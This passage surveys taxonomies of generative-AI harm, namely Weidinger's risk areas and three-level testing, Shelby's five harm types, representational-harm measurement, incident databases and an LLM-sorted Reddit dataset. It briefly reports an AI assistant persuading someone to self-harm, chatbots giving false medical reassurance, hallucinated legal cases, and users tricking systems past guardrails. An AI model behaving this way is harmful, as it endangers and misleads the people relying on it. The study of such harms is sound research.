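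The 2022 paper has a slightly narrower scope. It covers "raw" models, before anyone has built a particular product on them, with an exception only for general conversational agents. Weidinger and colleagues made manipulation a separate risk and merged several entries on information and misinformation. They still say there are 21 risks, though their headings list 20. This version became a starting point for later lists, including the MIT AI Risk Repository.

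Two labels also changed, with disinformation moving from anticipated to observed and unequal access from observed to anticipated. For disinformation, the 2022 paper cites a student who used GPT-3 to write convincing fake news, and research in which readers could not tell a model's fake news from a person's. The 2021 report had already described both. The standard had probably changed, since "observed" now meant that somebody had found evidence in language models, and a demonstration was enough. Unequal access was familiar from other technologies, but there was less evidence of it specific to these models. A change of label therefore does not prove that a harm had become more or less common.

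In their 2023 paper on sociotechnical evaluation, Weidinger and colleagues combined their taxonomy with other researchers' and extended it to images, audio and video. The new version again has six areas and 21 entries, but not the same ones. "Human autonomy and integrity" replaces human-computer interaction, so the heading now refers to what a person could lose instead of the form of the product. This area covers manipulation, overreliance, the use of a person's likeness without consent, and the use of artists' work without consent or fair payment.

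The paper now includes the treatment of data workers and the environmental impact of development, but it no longer has separate entries for surveillance, gendered assistants, or material harm from bad medical or legal advice. It marks its examples as real or hypothetical, which continues the earlier distinction in another form. Manipulation, which was only an anticipated risk two years earlier, now has a real example, in which an AI assistant persuaded someone to harm themselves.

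### Testing at three levels

The 2023 paper's main proposal is to test each risk at three levels. At the capability level, testers examine the system or its parts in isolation, including its outputs, training data and filters. At the human interaction level, they study people using the system, for example to see whether they believe false answers or the product works less well for some users. At the systemic impact level, they study effects on institutions, the natural environment and the economy, including jobs.

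Each level adds some of the context that the previous one leaves out, so the usual methods differ. Capability tests include attempts to provoke bad outputs and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Interaction tests include experiments, interviews and monitoring of real use. To study systemic effects, researchers can run pilot projects, make forecasts or compare conditions before and after a release.

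Weidinger and colleagues do not intend the three levels as successive stages. An economist can study the effects of a comparable technology before the new model exists, and a developer can keep testing outputs after the model's release. Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for capability tests to the model's developer, for interaction tests to the company that builds the application, and for systemic tests to governments and other outside groups. In practice, one company may both develop the model and sell the application, and outsiders may then depend on that company for data about how people use the application.

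### False medical advice at each level

Weidinger and colleagues apply the three levels of testing to misinformation in general. The levels can also be applied to an example from the 2021 report, in which a person with a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision asks a chatbot whether their health is at risk. The chatbot replies that they are probably just hungover, but these can be symptoms of an aneurysm, which needs emergency treatment.

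For a capability test, doctors could write a few hundred questions of this kind and judge the model's answers. They would have to check for missing warnings as well as factual errors. "Probably just hungover" may be true of most people who feel like this on a Sunday morning, but it omits the warning that matters. Testers should also judge how believable a bad answer is, because an absurd one is unlikely to keep anybody away from hospital. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives false reassurance in 2% of its answers.

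An interaction test would give volunteers a description of the illness and let them consult the chatbot in their own words. Suppose 1,000 people take part and half of them forget to mention the double vision. The model falsely reassures 10 of the 500 who give all the symptoms (2%) and 100 of the 500 who don't (20%). The overall rate is 11%, more than five times the rate in the capability test of the same model. If 60% of the 110 people it reassured would follow the advice, 66 would stay at home.

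The experimenters also need a comparison group of people who rely on whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine or a relative. If 100 out of 1,000 people in that group would stay at home, and everyone else in both groups would seek help, the chatbot reduces the number of dangerous delays, even though it has misled 110 people. A developer who knew only the 2% figure could not have predicted either result.

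The experiment is limited because the volunteers are not ill, and one session can't show whether people stop checking the chatbot's answers after months of good advice. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that controlled experiments in general identify causes more clearly but may not reflect real use. They also thought it was too early to replace the volunteers with simulated ones.

At the systemic level, a health service might introduce the chatbot in some districts first and compare how late patients with serious symptoms arrive at hospital there and elsewhere. The evaluation should also cover people who don't use the chatbot. If managers close a telephone advice line because the chatbot seems to have replaced it, people without a smartphone may be worse off. Effects that appear in a small pilot can disappear once everybody has adopted the system. Evidence from real use is the most relevant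 to the public, but some of the harm may already have happened by the time it is available.

### What the existing tests covered

Weidinger and colleagues then looked at which of these tests existed. They gathered the evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, including only those that had been used on a generative AI system. They sorted each by area of risk, type of output and level of testing, and found three gaps.

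One gap was that few or no tests covered information and safety harms, human autonomy, or socioeconomic and environmental harms. Coverage was uneven even in the well-studied areas. Of 83 evaluations of representation harms, 17% covered associations between occupations and just two genders, while disability, age, religion and social class received much less attention.

The evaluations also covered some types of output poorly. Three quarters concerned text, only four dealt with audio and none dealt with video, although systems that generated convincing speech and music already existed. The remaining gap was in context, since most tests examined capability and few involved users or wider effects.

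Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, repeated the review with a systematic search. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 and found the same three gaps. There were still four evaluations of audio and none of video. They counted 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, of which 23% measured associations between binary gender and occupation. The increase from 17% may come from the different search, so it doesn't show that research was becoming narrower.

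They offer a plausible reason for the concentration on occupations. Researchers had built two benchmarks, Winogender and Winobias, to study how software works out whom a pronoun refers to, and sentences about nurses and engineers suited that purpose. Others then reused the benchmarks as general tests of social bias, and researchers who built new tests for images copied their focus on occupations.

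Tests with users are scarce for other reasons too. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and outsiders can run them on a company's model without seeing its training data or its users. Companies also tend to publish benchmark results when they announce a new model. Rauh and colleagues suggest borrowing established methods from psychology, economics and ethnography, which would require developers to hire or fund people who know how to use them.

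A large number of tests doesn't prove good coverage, because twenty tests of the same stereotype cover less than three tests of different ones. A count of zero is more informative, but only about published work, because companies may test products with users and not disclose the results, as Weidinger and colleagues point out. Rauh and colleagues also searched only in English.

Researchers had run studies with human users by 2023. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments in which AI-generated texts changed people's views on policy more than human-written texts did, and several in which AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation did. Most such experiments isolate one effect, such as persuasion. They provide less evidence about a particular product, whose users may have different aims and talk to it for months.

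Newer research is not always at a higher level. The two 2026 studies of OLMo 3 in the previous section are capability tests, because they examined stories and answers that the model produced. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) involved people, but only to judge finished answers. PIRG's tests of talking toys came closer to real use because they included long conversations, but adults stood in for the children. A study with children would show more about how they respond, but it would expose them to the conversations that worried the testers.

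## Shelby and colleagues: five types of harm

Shelby and colleagues sort harms by what happens to people. A reader looking for suicide could start with a single entry, "diminished health and well-being", whereas Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy covers it under two risk areas. Eight of the eleven authors in Shelby's group worked at Google, and the group wrote for practitioners who knew little about harms.

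### How 172 sources became five types

The taxonomy comes from a scoping review, a survey that maps what researchers have written about a subject. In February 2022 the team began searching the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a database, for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", "data harm" and "sociotechnical harm". They found 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates. They found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of non-governmental and professional organisations. Of these 210 sources, they excluded 38 that were off topic or had no full text, which left 172.

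Two researchers independently read the sources and gave each new kind of harm a code, or short label. They stopped looking for more sources when further reading produced no new codes, and finished in July 2022. The team grouped the codes using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers form themes through repeated reading and discussion and accept that their own standpoint affects the result. They merged near-synonyms, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". If one term dominated a cluster, they named the cluster after it. They repeated the clustering three times.

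This is a good way to learn what computing researchers call harm, but it can't show how common any harm is, because a dozen papers may discuss the same few systems. Another team might have grouped the harms in the same sources differently, and the method can't determine which grouping is right. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources were mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and that they did not survey the work of community campaigners. Harms that people had suffered but no researcher had described could not appear in the list.

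### The types and their sub-types

Representational and allocative harm have the meanings that Barocas and colleagues gave them in 2017. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Interpersonal harm covers damage to relations between people, and to a person's control, safety, health or privacy. Societal harm is damage to things people share, such as public knowledge or the environment.

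| Type | Sub-type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping | Outputs repeat general beliefs about what a group is like | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women |
| | Demeaning | Outputs present a group as lower in status | Toxicity filters are more likely to flag text that merely mentions disabled or LGBTQ people |
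| | Erasing | A group, or something closely tied to it, is absent or goes unrecognised | A search for "lesbian wedding" returns straight weddings |
| | Alienating | A system ignores the relevance of someone's group to what it shows | People who are missing from image results feel that they don't belong |
| | Denying self-identification | A system assigns people to groups without their knowledge or consent | An app that recognises only two genders misclassifies its user |
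| | Reifying categories | A system treats social categories as natural and fixed | Gender recognition software compares a face with a template |
| Allocative | Opportunity loss | Some people have less access to information, services or resources | Advertisers hide housing advertisements from people of certain races |
| | Economic loss | A system costs people money or income | Software stops payments to video makers over words with several meanings, which affects queer and trans creators most |
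| Quality of service | Alienation | People feel frustrated or excluded when a product fails them | A user resents having to change how they speak to a voice assistant |
| | Increased labour | Some groups need more effort to get the same result | A speaker rephrases a request until the software understands |
| | Service or benefit loss | A product loses some or all of its value for a group | A dictated message conveys the opposite of what the speaker meant |
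| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or control | A system reduces a person's autonomy | A photo app shows someone at work a picture of their dead mother |
| | Technology-facilitated violence | People use a system's features to harass or attack others | A woman whose former partner keeps appearing finds a second person connected to her car's app |
| | Diminished health and well-being | A system causes physical or emotional damage | Advertisements for maternity clothes follow a user who has had a miscarriage |
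| | Privacy violation | Personal information spreads, or software infers it, against a person's wishes | A shop's software infers a pregnancy that the customer's father does not know about |
| Societal | Information harms | False or misleading information spreads, or people share true information to cause harm | Users cannot tell how an algorithm decides what they see |
| | Cultural harms | A system damages a community's values, property or means of communication | An image search for "thug" shows mostly Black men |
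| | Political and civic harms | People lose political influence or civil rights | Bots create a false impression of mass agreement |
| | Socio-economic harms | Imbalances of wealth and power grow across society | Companies exploit workers in the AI supply chain |
| | Environmental harms | Systems deplete or pollute natural resources, or damage the built environment | Server farms consume water and fuel and leave electronic waste |

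The societal entries include harms that earlier frameworks left out, such as the distress of the Kenyan data workers, which fits under socio-economic harms.

Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms all depend on comparisons between social groups. A chatbot that gives everyone equally bad medical advice therefore causes no quality-of-service harm, although it may still damage people's health.

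All three quality-of-service examples come from *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), a study of how speech recognition errors affect African American users. The sub-types therefore fit voice products best, but they can be applied to text. Someone who rewrites a question in standard English because a chatbot answers it better that way is also doing extra work.

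### Speech recognition in 2020 and now

Shelby and colleagues support "increased labour" with evidence that speech recognition software makes 35 errors per hundred words spoken by Black speakers and 19 per hundred spoken by white speakers (word error rates of 0.35 and 0.19). An error is a word that the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds.

These figures are averages for five commercial systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which Koenecke and colleagues tested on recorded interviews in a 2020 study. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures, quotes their finding that the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Koenecke and colleagues therefore attributed the gap to the part of the software that processes sound. Grammar also seems to matter, since later work cited in *Pruning for Efficiency,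 Paying in Fairness* (2026) linked errors to features of African American English such as the habitual "be", as in "she be working".

The figures of 0.35 and 0.19 are now out of date. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available systems on Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine. With the most accurate system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, their error rate was 8.5%, compared with 2.8% for white speakers. The gap of 5.7 percentage points is much smaller than the 16 points of 2020, but the ratio is larger, at about 3 compared with 1.8. Read speech is easier to transcribe than interviews, so the two studies do not measure a trend.

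OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 came close to equality, with error rates of 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. The Qwen system was less equal but made fewer errors for both groups. Which system does less quality-of-service harm here depends on whether the term means the difference between groups, which is smaller for Whisper, or the trouble that errors cause Black speakers, which is smaller for Qwen. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and the relative gap.

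Newer systems do not automatically close such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset, they compared mainstream American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average error rate, so the gaps they report are worst cases. The average gaps ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and only two of the eight shrank significantly over the period.

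A likely reason is what Suresh and Guttag call evaluation bias. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the developers' technical reports considered accent diversity at all. Metzger and colleagues argue that developers would quickly notice if a new system became worse at mainstream American English, but might miss the same fault with Vietnamese or Cantonese accents.

### Two types that hold most of the codes

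Before any grouping, the 172 sources yielded 14 codes for representational harm, 11 for allocative harm, 10 for quality-of-service harm, 66 for interpersonal harm and 68 for societal harm. An interpersonal sub-type therefore combines 16 or 17 codes on average, while a representational sub-type combines two or three.

The sub-type "diminished health and well-being", for example, includes collisions, emotional distress, misgendering, wrong inferences about someone's health and damage to reputation. An engineer can look for collisions on a test track but would have to talk to users to learn about distress, so a single test for the whole sub-type will miss most of these harms.

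The counts measure the variety of descriptions, not the number of incidents. They also partly reflect the state of the research, which already had widely accepted terms for the first three types. Shelby and colleagues adopted those terms, but developed the interpersonal and societal types only as they sorted the codes. Many of the chatbot harms in earlier sections are interpersonal, including Tessa's diet advice and the bank details that Lee Luda gave out, so a chatbot's developer may most need the taxonomy for harms that it defines least precisely.

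Some entries also differ only in scale. Shelby and colleagues list the income artists lose when language models imitate their ideas as economic loss, which is an allocative harm. They list the weakening of the creative economy by image generators as a socio-economic harm to society. They use the search for "thug" as an example of cultural harm, but it could equally illustrate stereotyping. They expected such overlaps and advise readers to consider several types together. About 80% of their sources described more than one kind of harm.

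### Alienation, and a circle in the search

Alienation appears twice in the taxonomy. As a representational harm, it means that a system ignores the relevance of someone's social group. As a quality-of-service harm, it is the frustration or estrangement a person feels while using a product that works badly for them. Only the second is defined as a feeling, but the example for the first is also a feeling, that of not belonging.

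Shelby and colleagues took the representational version from Katzman and colleagues and found no other source that described it. Katzman and colleagues no longer list it as a separate type in the published version of their paper. They give the example of software that labels a picture of marching suffragists "people", "walking" and "street", and treat the missing reference to women as a form of erasure.

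*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the five types for developers of generative AI and keeps alienation only under quality of service. However, it defines alienation as a model's failure to acknowledge someone's identity, which is close to the representational meaning. The two meanings call for different remedies. Developers need better recordings if a voice assistant misunderstands a user's accent, but better recordings will not help if it understands every word and its answers never mention people like the user.

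Another problem is that the search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", because these terms had dominated the machine learning literature since 2017. The team then found strong agreement on them, but a search for two phrases will find authors who use those phrases. Naming clusters after dominant terms favors the two phrases further. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that harms naturally fall into these two types.

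The search terms did not fully determine the categories. The team also found agreement on "quality-of-service harm", which was not a search term, and the citations led to research on stalking and domestic abuse that used quite different words. Still, a search that started from "online abuse" or "consumer protection" might have produced other main headings.

### What counts as representational harm in generated text

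A story in which every nurse is a woman may leave no record of harm and no identifiable person who lost out, whereas a wrongly refused loan leaves both. Researchers disagree about whether the harm in such a story lies in the text, in its readers' minds or in the standing of women generally, and their answers lead to different tests.

Katzman and colleagues chose the group's standing. They recognise four representational harms: reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing. Assigning a gender to somebody without asking is in their view a harm to that individual, which can lead to any of the four. They then describe five ways of measuring "fairness" in software that labels images:

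- searching the labels for ones known to be offensive;
- comparing how often different groups receive a label;
- comparing accuracy between groups;
- changing one detail of a picture to see whether the labels change;
- examining what the model has learned internally.

Each of the five techniques can measure any of the four harms. A gap in accuracy, for example, may be evidence of stereotyping if software recognises male doctors more reliably, and of erasure if it recognises objects from richer countries more reliably. Readers therefore cannot tell from a score alone which harm the researchers meant to measure. For this reason, Laird, Barocas and colleagues used several techniques for each harm they studied in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*.

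A remedy for one harm can also cause another. Removing all gender labels avoids treating gender as something visible in a face, but it can also hide women from view. When Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the choice of remedy should depend on how the system is used. A social media company might remove a risky label, while developers of a tool that describes pictures for blind people might consider the loss of information worse than an occasional mistake.

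Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object that most definitions of representational harm cover only observable behaviour. They want to include changes in what people think and feel, such as considering fewer careers, fearing they will confirm a stereotype, or losing a sense of belonging. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these, including the Social Phobia Inventory and the Perceived Cohesion Scale. Chien and Danks also argue that a negative association is not always wrong. A model that links less education with lower creditworthiness may describe the economy correctly, and hiding the link could lead lenders to approve loans without the support borrowers need.

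The approach Chien and Danks propose would produce the most direct evidence of injury, but it is expensive because researchers would have to question people before and after they used a system, and perhaps follow them for years. Even then, it would be hard to attribute a loss of confidence to one conversation. Frequent questionnaires would annoy users, and questions about identity would raise privacy concerns. Chien and Danks's paper gives a plan and a worked example but no measurements.

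Corvi and colleagues start from the text. They use speech act theory to define three kinds of output:

- Stereotyping presents members of a group as alike and different from others, and treats some trait as a mark of truly belonging.
- Demeaning also sets a group apart and lowers it, but without making the trait a test of membership.
- Erasing makes a social hierarchy look simpler than it is, for example by denying that a group exists or that its needs differ.

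They divide these into 36 patterns that annotators can look for. Some, such as slurs, are obvious, but others are easy to miss. Praising a group as "so brave", for example, counts as demeaning because it reduces people to one flattering trait.

Corvi and colleagues also use this scheme to reclassify harms from other researchers' lists. Su Lin Blodgett's 2021 taxonomy includes reduced participation in public debate, which they classify as an effect. Researchers can't measure this effect by reading a system's outputs and would have to study how people behave over time. Corvi and colleagues also reverse part of Katzman and colleagues' account, which treated denying someone the chance to identify themselves as a possible cause of stereotyping and the other harms. They instead treat that denial, along with reifying a group, as a consequence of a system's statements about people.

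They don't cleanly separate text from effect, because they hold that an output of these kinds entrenches an unjust hierarchy as soon as the system generates it, before it has changed anyone's beliefs. Researchers can therefore count the harm from text alone, but only because the definition treats generating such an output as harmful. A critic who thinks harm requires a victim would accept the count as a measure of bad outputs but would still ask whom those outputs had hurt.

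Chien and Danks asked ChatGPT to name famous soccer stars, and it listed only men. Researchers would assess this answer differently depending on the approach they chose. A researcher who follows Katzman and colleagues could repeat the question a thousand times and count the women, but would have to decide what share would be fair. Annotators using Corvi and colleagues' patterns would easily catch a claim that women's soccer isn't real soccer. They would find a list of men harder to flag because it contains no statement about women, and Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that erasure often consists of leaving a group out. Chien and Danks would ask whether girls who read the list became less interested in playing.

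The same difference affects the study by Gadhia and colleagues, in which OLMo 3 wrote stories about workers. A single story about a female secretary does not stereotype anyone, and the stereotype appears only as a pattern across many stories. Corvi and colleagues say that their scheme does not yet cover such patterns. The scheme is better suited to single insulting or dismissive sentences, which a count of the stories' characters would miss.

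*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews with 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models. These practitioners were often unable to use the public datasets, metrics and tools for measuring representational harms. Some didn't measure what the practitioners wanted to know, and practical or institutional barriers kept them from using others, including useful ones. Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that clearer definitions will solve only some of them.

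### What the five types leave out

Shelby and colleagues do not classify harms by intent, cause, likelihood or severity. "Information harms" include both honest mistakes and deliberate lies, although a developer would need different defences against them. "Diminished health and well-being" includes both an unwelcome advertisement and a car crash, without indicating which is worse. Shelby and colleagues warn against using the taxonomy alone to calculate how harmful a system is, and intend it to supplement an organisation's existing assessments.

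Smith and colleagues discuss harms at six stages, from choosing a problem to monitoring a finished product, which adds some information about causes. They also add "downstream harms" to the societal type, meaning damage that results when people use a model in ways its developers did not intend. But unintended use is a cause, and its result could be an injury, a privacy violation or almost any other harm on the list.

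Shelby and colleagues' literature review ended in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It included research on language models and image generators, such as Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 paper, but could not include studies of what happens when very large numbers of people talk to the same general-purpose chatbot every day. A user's emotional dependence on a chatbot could count as a loss of agency, as diminished well-being or as both, but it is not listed among the 20 sub-types.

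## Taxonomies built from reported incidents and user complaints

Literature reviews such as Shelby and colleagues' cannot show which harms are common, so some researchers have started from news reports of incidents and, more recently, complaints that people post online.

Reported incidents can differ greatly from the risks that developers and researchers describe. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the warnings that developers publish with their models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, the risks that researchers had described in published frameworks, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents and 17% of the researchers' risks, but only 4% of the developers' warnings, which were mostly about bias and technical faults. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the researchers' risks and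 4% of the incidents.

GPT-4o did much of the sorting. When Rao and colleagues tested it on risks that people had already classified, it chose the same category 83% of the time. Errors at that rate might explain the gap between 22% and 17%, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 22% and 4%.

### Incident databases and a taxonomy for the public

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects cases in which AI systems did damage or failed. Contributors submit reports, mostly from the news, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event. People also review the entries in a similar collection, AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC). The OECD also runs an incident monitor, but software compiles it from news articles.

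In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) used earlier taxonomies and a large repository of incidents to write a list of harms that members of the public could use. Its nine main categories are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental harm. A parent whose child is afraid of a talking toy could look under "psychological" without knowing what a representational harm is. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped the list would help charities and individuals recognise and report harms.

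They refined the list with experts and through annotation tests, in which several people classify the same incidents. If people often choose different categories, the definitions may be unclear, or the incidents may involve more than one harm. According to Li and colleagues, the tests used 39 incident reports, or about four per main category. That is enough to expose a confusing definition but too few to show that people can apply every category consistently.

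### What 499 incidents contained

Li and colleagues combined these nine categories with Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 taxonomy, then revised the result while reviewing 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AIID and AIAAIC. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two affected parties, up to two harms, and every contributing failure mode.

Two of the researchers practised coding together on a tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest separately and met from time to time to settle every disagreement. They did not report how often they disagreed, so readers can't tell how much the results depend on those discussions.

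The finished taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories. Nine of the categories are from Abercrombie and colleagues, and the other three are misinformation, representation and toxicity, and privacy and security. Only one harm, "overburdening ecosystems", did not appear in the literature reviewed for the taxonomy. It occurs when generated material overwhelms a place intended for human work. Several magazines, for example, closed their online submissions after an influx of poor AI-generated writing.

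Autonomy harms were the most common category. They came most often from malicious use, which was largely impersonation, such as criminals using fake recordings of company executives to commit fraud. Environmental harms were so rare that Li and colleagues left them out of their chart of harms and failure modes.

They gave exact counts for the 14 failure modes:

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents |
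|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Problematic data collection and use | Developers gather or use data indiscriminately, often without informed consent | 86 |
| | Poor-quality training data | The data is biased, lopsided or full of errors | 25 |
| | Resource demands | Training or running the system costs too much in materials or human effort | 3 |
| Development and evaluation | Hallucination | The system presents false claims as facts | 56 |
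| | Failure to comply with contextual norms | The output is not what users could expect, such as gibberish | 36 |
| | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting | Users trick the system into misbehaving | 19 |
| | Failure of safety guardrails | A safety feature fails or creates a new problem | 13 |
| | Failure of commonsense reasoning | The system makes errors of basic logic | 2 |
| Release | Unanticipated use | The developer did not foresee a plausible use | 6 |
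| | Lack of transparency | The developer does not explain the system's abilities and limits clearly | 3 |
| Use | Malicious use | Somebody uses the system to harm others | 198 |
| | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | Somebody uses AI where others expect human work | 80 |
| | Improper use | A user fails to check output in work that demands professional standards | 23 |
| | Contested use | People disagree about whether anyone used AI | 7 |

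Malicious use contributed to about 40% of the incidents and hallucination to 11%. Hallucination was prevalent among systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common failure mode for images, audio and video.

Some harms occurred only because two things went wrong, so preventing either one would have prevented the harm. For example, when people submitted invented legal cases to a court, a chatbot had made up the cases and the person using it had not checked them. One Canadian lawyer said she had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, so a clear warning might have been enough to prevent the harm.

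### Harm to people who had not used the system

Li and colleagues separated people who use or build a system from those who do neither. The second group includes the subject of a deepfake, a magazine that unknowingly receives generated stories, a community such as visual artists, and society at large. Most incidents hurt this second group. Autonomy harms fell on someone other than the user in all but one case, and political and economic harms fell on society in all but one. Only reputational harms tended to fall on users and developers.

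This affects the choice of tests. Hallucination was the most frequent failure mode behind harm to users and developers, so a benchmark of factual accuracy mainly protects those groups. It does not protect a woman whose classmate uses an image generator that works as intended to make pornographic pictures of her.

The coding rules may have strengthened the result. If an incident involved more than two kinds of harm, the coders kept the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the scale of the affected party. They could therefore drop a harm to the user and keep a harm to society. The earlier analysis that found mostly harm to users covered 639 incidents with AI of all kinds and used language models to classify them. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI itself, but the different methods may explain part of it.

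Tables of incident counts also make causes look more certain than they are. Li and colleagues wrote in a draft dated May 2025 that most incidents were "caused by" use-related issues, but changed this to "associated with" in the version they published that October. The change is sensible because public reports often contain too little detail to establish a cause.

### How a language model sorted 575,000 Reddit posts

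An incident has to attract a reporter or a volunteer before it reaches a database. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, went instead to Reddit, a discussion site where people complain about AI without anyone asking them to. Four of the five authors work at Google, and the fifth did the research there as a student. They used a Google language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, for each of these steps:

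1. The model read 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in 1,000 forums where AI harms were a frequent subject. It selected about 575,000 that described a harm or a serious worry.
2. It summarised each selected post in two or three sentences.
3. It extracted short phrases from the summaries, such as "API token leaks", and produced 1.6 million of them.
4. It merged similar phrases in batches of 200 until 43,000 remained.
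5. It arranged the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories with 47 sub-categories, and wrote a definition for each.
6. It went back to the full posts and gave each one every label that fitted.

The researchers wrote the instructions and checked samples but did not give the model an existing taxonomy to start from. The computing cost about $3,500, so a company or regulator could afford to repeat the exercise regularly.

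| Category | Posts | Sub-categories, largest first |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | Minor annoyances; disrupted work; subscriptions and paywalls; giving up on a product |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 94,005 | Ignored instructions; false facts; faulty code; wrong calculations |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | Anxiety about AI; addiction and over-reliance; grief at losing a companion chatbot; mental health crises and self-harm |
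| Technical failures | 80,345 | Bugs and crashes; forgotten conversations; updates that break things; outages |
| Platform governance | 77,704 | Excessive moderation; no human to appeal to; wrongful bans; sudden changes to a service |
| Privacy violations | 73,815 | Exposed personal data; surveillance; training on data without consent; leaked business data |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | Software that manages gig workers; recommendation systems; demographic discrimination; hiring |
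| Financial harm | 65,094 | Job losses; fraud and scams; unexpected bills; predatory lending and debt collection |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 50,670 | Faulty smart devices and robots; failed use of software tools; runaway agents; self-driving cars |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | Deepfakes; unlabelled low-quality content; sellers' exaggerated claims; political disinformation |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | Manipulated prompts; malware and cyberattacks; stolen credentials; insecure third-party software |
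| Intellectual property | 9,157 | Imitation of artists; use of copyrighted code and data; plagiarism |

A post can appear in several categories. "User frustration" covers 45% of posts. Many of these are routine complaints, for example about long-winded answers, and Rowe and colleagues consider them a low priority for policymakers.

The list also mixes harms, such as grief, with failure modes, such as false statements, and with risks. "Anxiety about AI" combines a harm, the distress of people who fear for their jobs, with a risk, the job losses themselves.

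### How far to trust the labels

Two researchers checked the first step on 50 posts the model had selected and 50 it had rejected. Their results imply that 35 of the selected posts concerned AI harm, a precision of 70%, and so did one of the rejected posts. If the sample is typical, about 170,000 of the dataset's 575,000 posts do not concern AI harm. Rowe and colleagues accepted this because they preferred including irrelevant posts to missing harms.

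They report that the model found 35 of the 36 posts about harm (97%) in a balanced sample. But the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected, so the balanced sample underrepresents rejected posts. If one in 50 rejected posts concerned harm, the model missed about 100,000 posts about harm and found only about 80% of the total. The evidence for both percentages is weak because they depend on the single post about harm that the model missed in the sample.

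In the last step, two researchers judged whether all, some or none of the model's labels were correct for each of 60 posts. They gave the same answer for 43 posts (71.7%). After discussing the rest, they accepted 89.2% of the labels.

People who answer at random also agree sometimes. Measures of annotator agreement usually correct for this with the formula

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

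Rowe and colleagues report reviewer agreement of 0.645 on Gwet's AC1 and 0.309 on the better-known Cohen's kappa. The two measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement, and these scores imply about 20% for AC1 and 59% for kappa. Kappa can be very low when nearly all answers are the same, even if reviewers rarely disagree, so Rowe and colleagues give more weight to AC1. They still describe the agreement as modest and attribute this to vague posts and blurred boundaries between harms.

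Even the 71.7% figure may overstate the taxonomy's reliability, because the reviewers judged labels they could already see. People choosing for themselves from all 59 categories and sub-categories would have had many more ways to disagree. The check also did not measure how often the model left out a label it should have applied. The counts can therefore support the claim that privacy complaints far outnumber copyright complaints, but not the claim that technical failures are more common than problems with platform governance.

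### Comparison with an expert list

Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit taxonomy with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy, which experts derived from published frameworks. Two researchers judged the matches separately, agreed on 21 of the 24, and settled the rest by discussion. They concluded that the Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of the MIT categories, partly covered eight, and did not cover three.

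The three missing subjects were the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Among the partial matches, the Reddit taxonomy included cyberattacks but not weapons, and opaque companies but not models whose workings nobody can interpret. Some posts discussed the missing subjects, but too few for the model to create a category. The method makes such omissions likely because the model discarded the 23,000 rarest of its 43,000 merged phrases before it built the categories. People also seldom experience the concentration of power as an event in their own lives that they could complain about.

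Some of the matches were generous. The researchers counted "exposure to toxic content" as covered by matching it with sub-categories including deepfakes, self-harm and recommendation systems, although none of the 47 sub-categories deals specifically with hateful or insulting text.

The Reddit taxonomy also had entries that the MIT list lacked, including unfair treatment of gig workers by software, extra work for employees when managers introduce AI too early, and grief at the loss of a companion chatbot. About 8,500 posts expressed this grief, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent for it in any expert taxonomy they reviewed.

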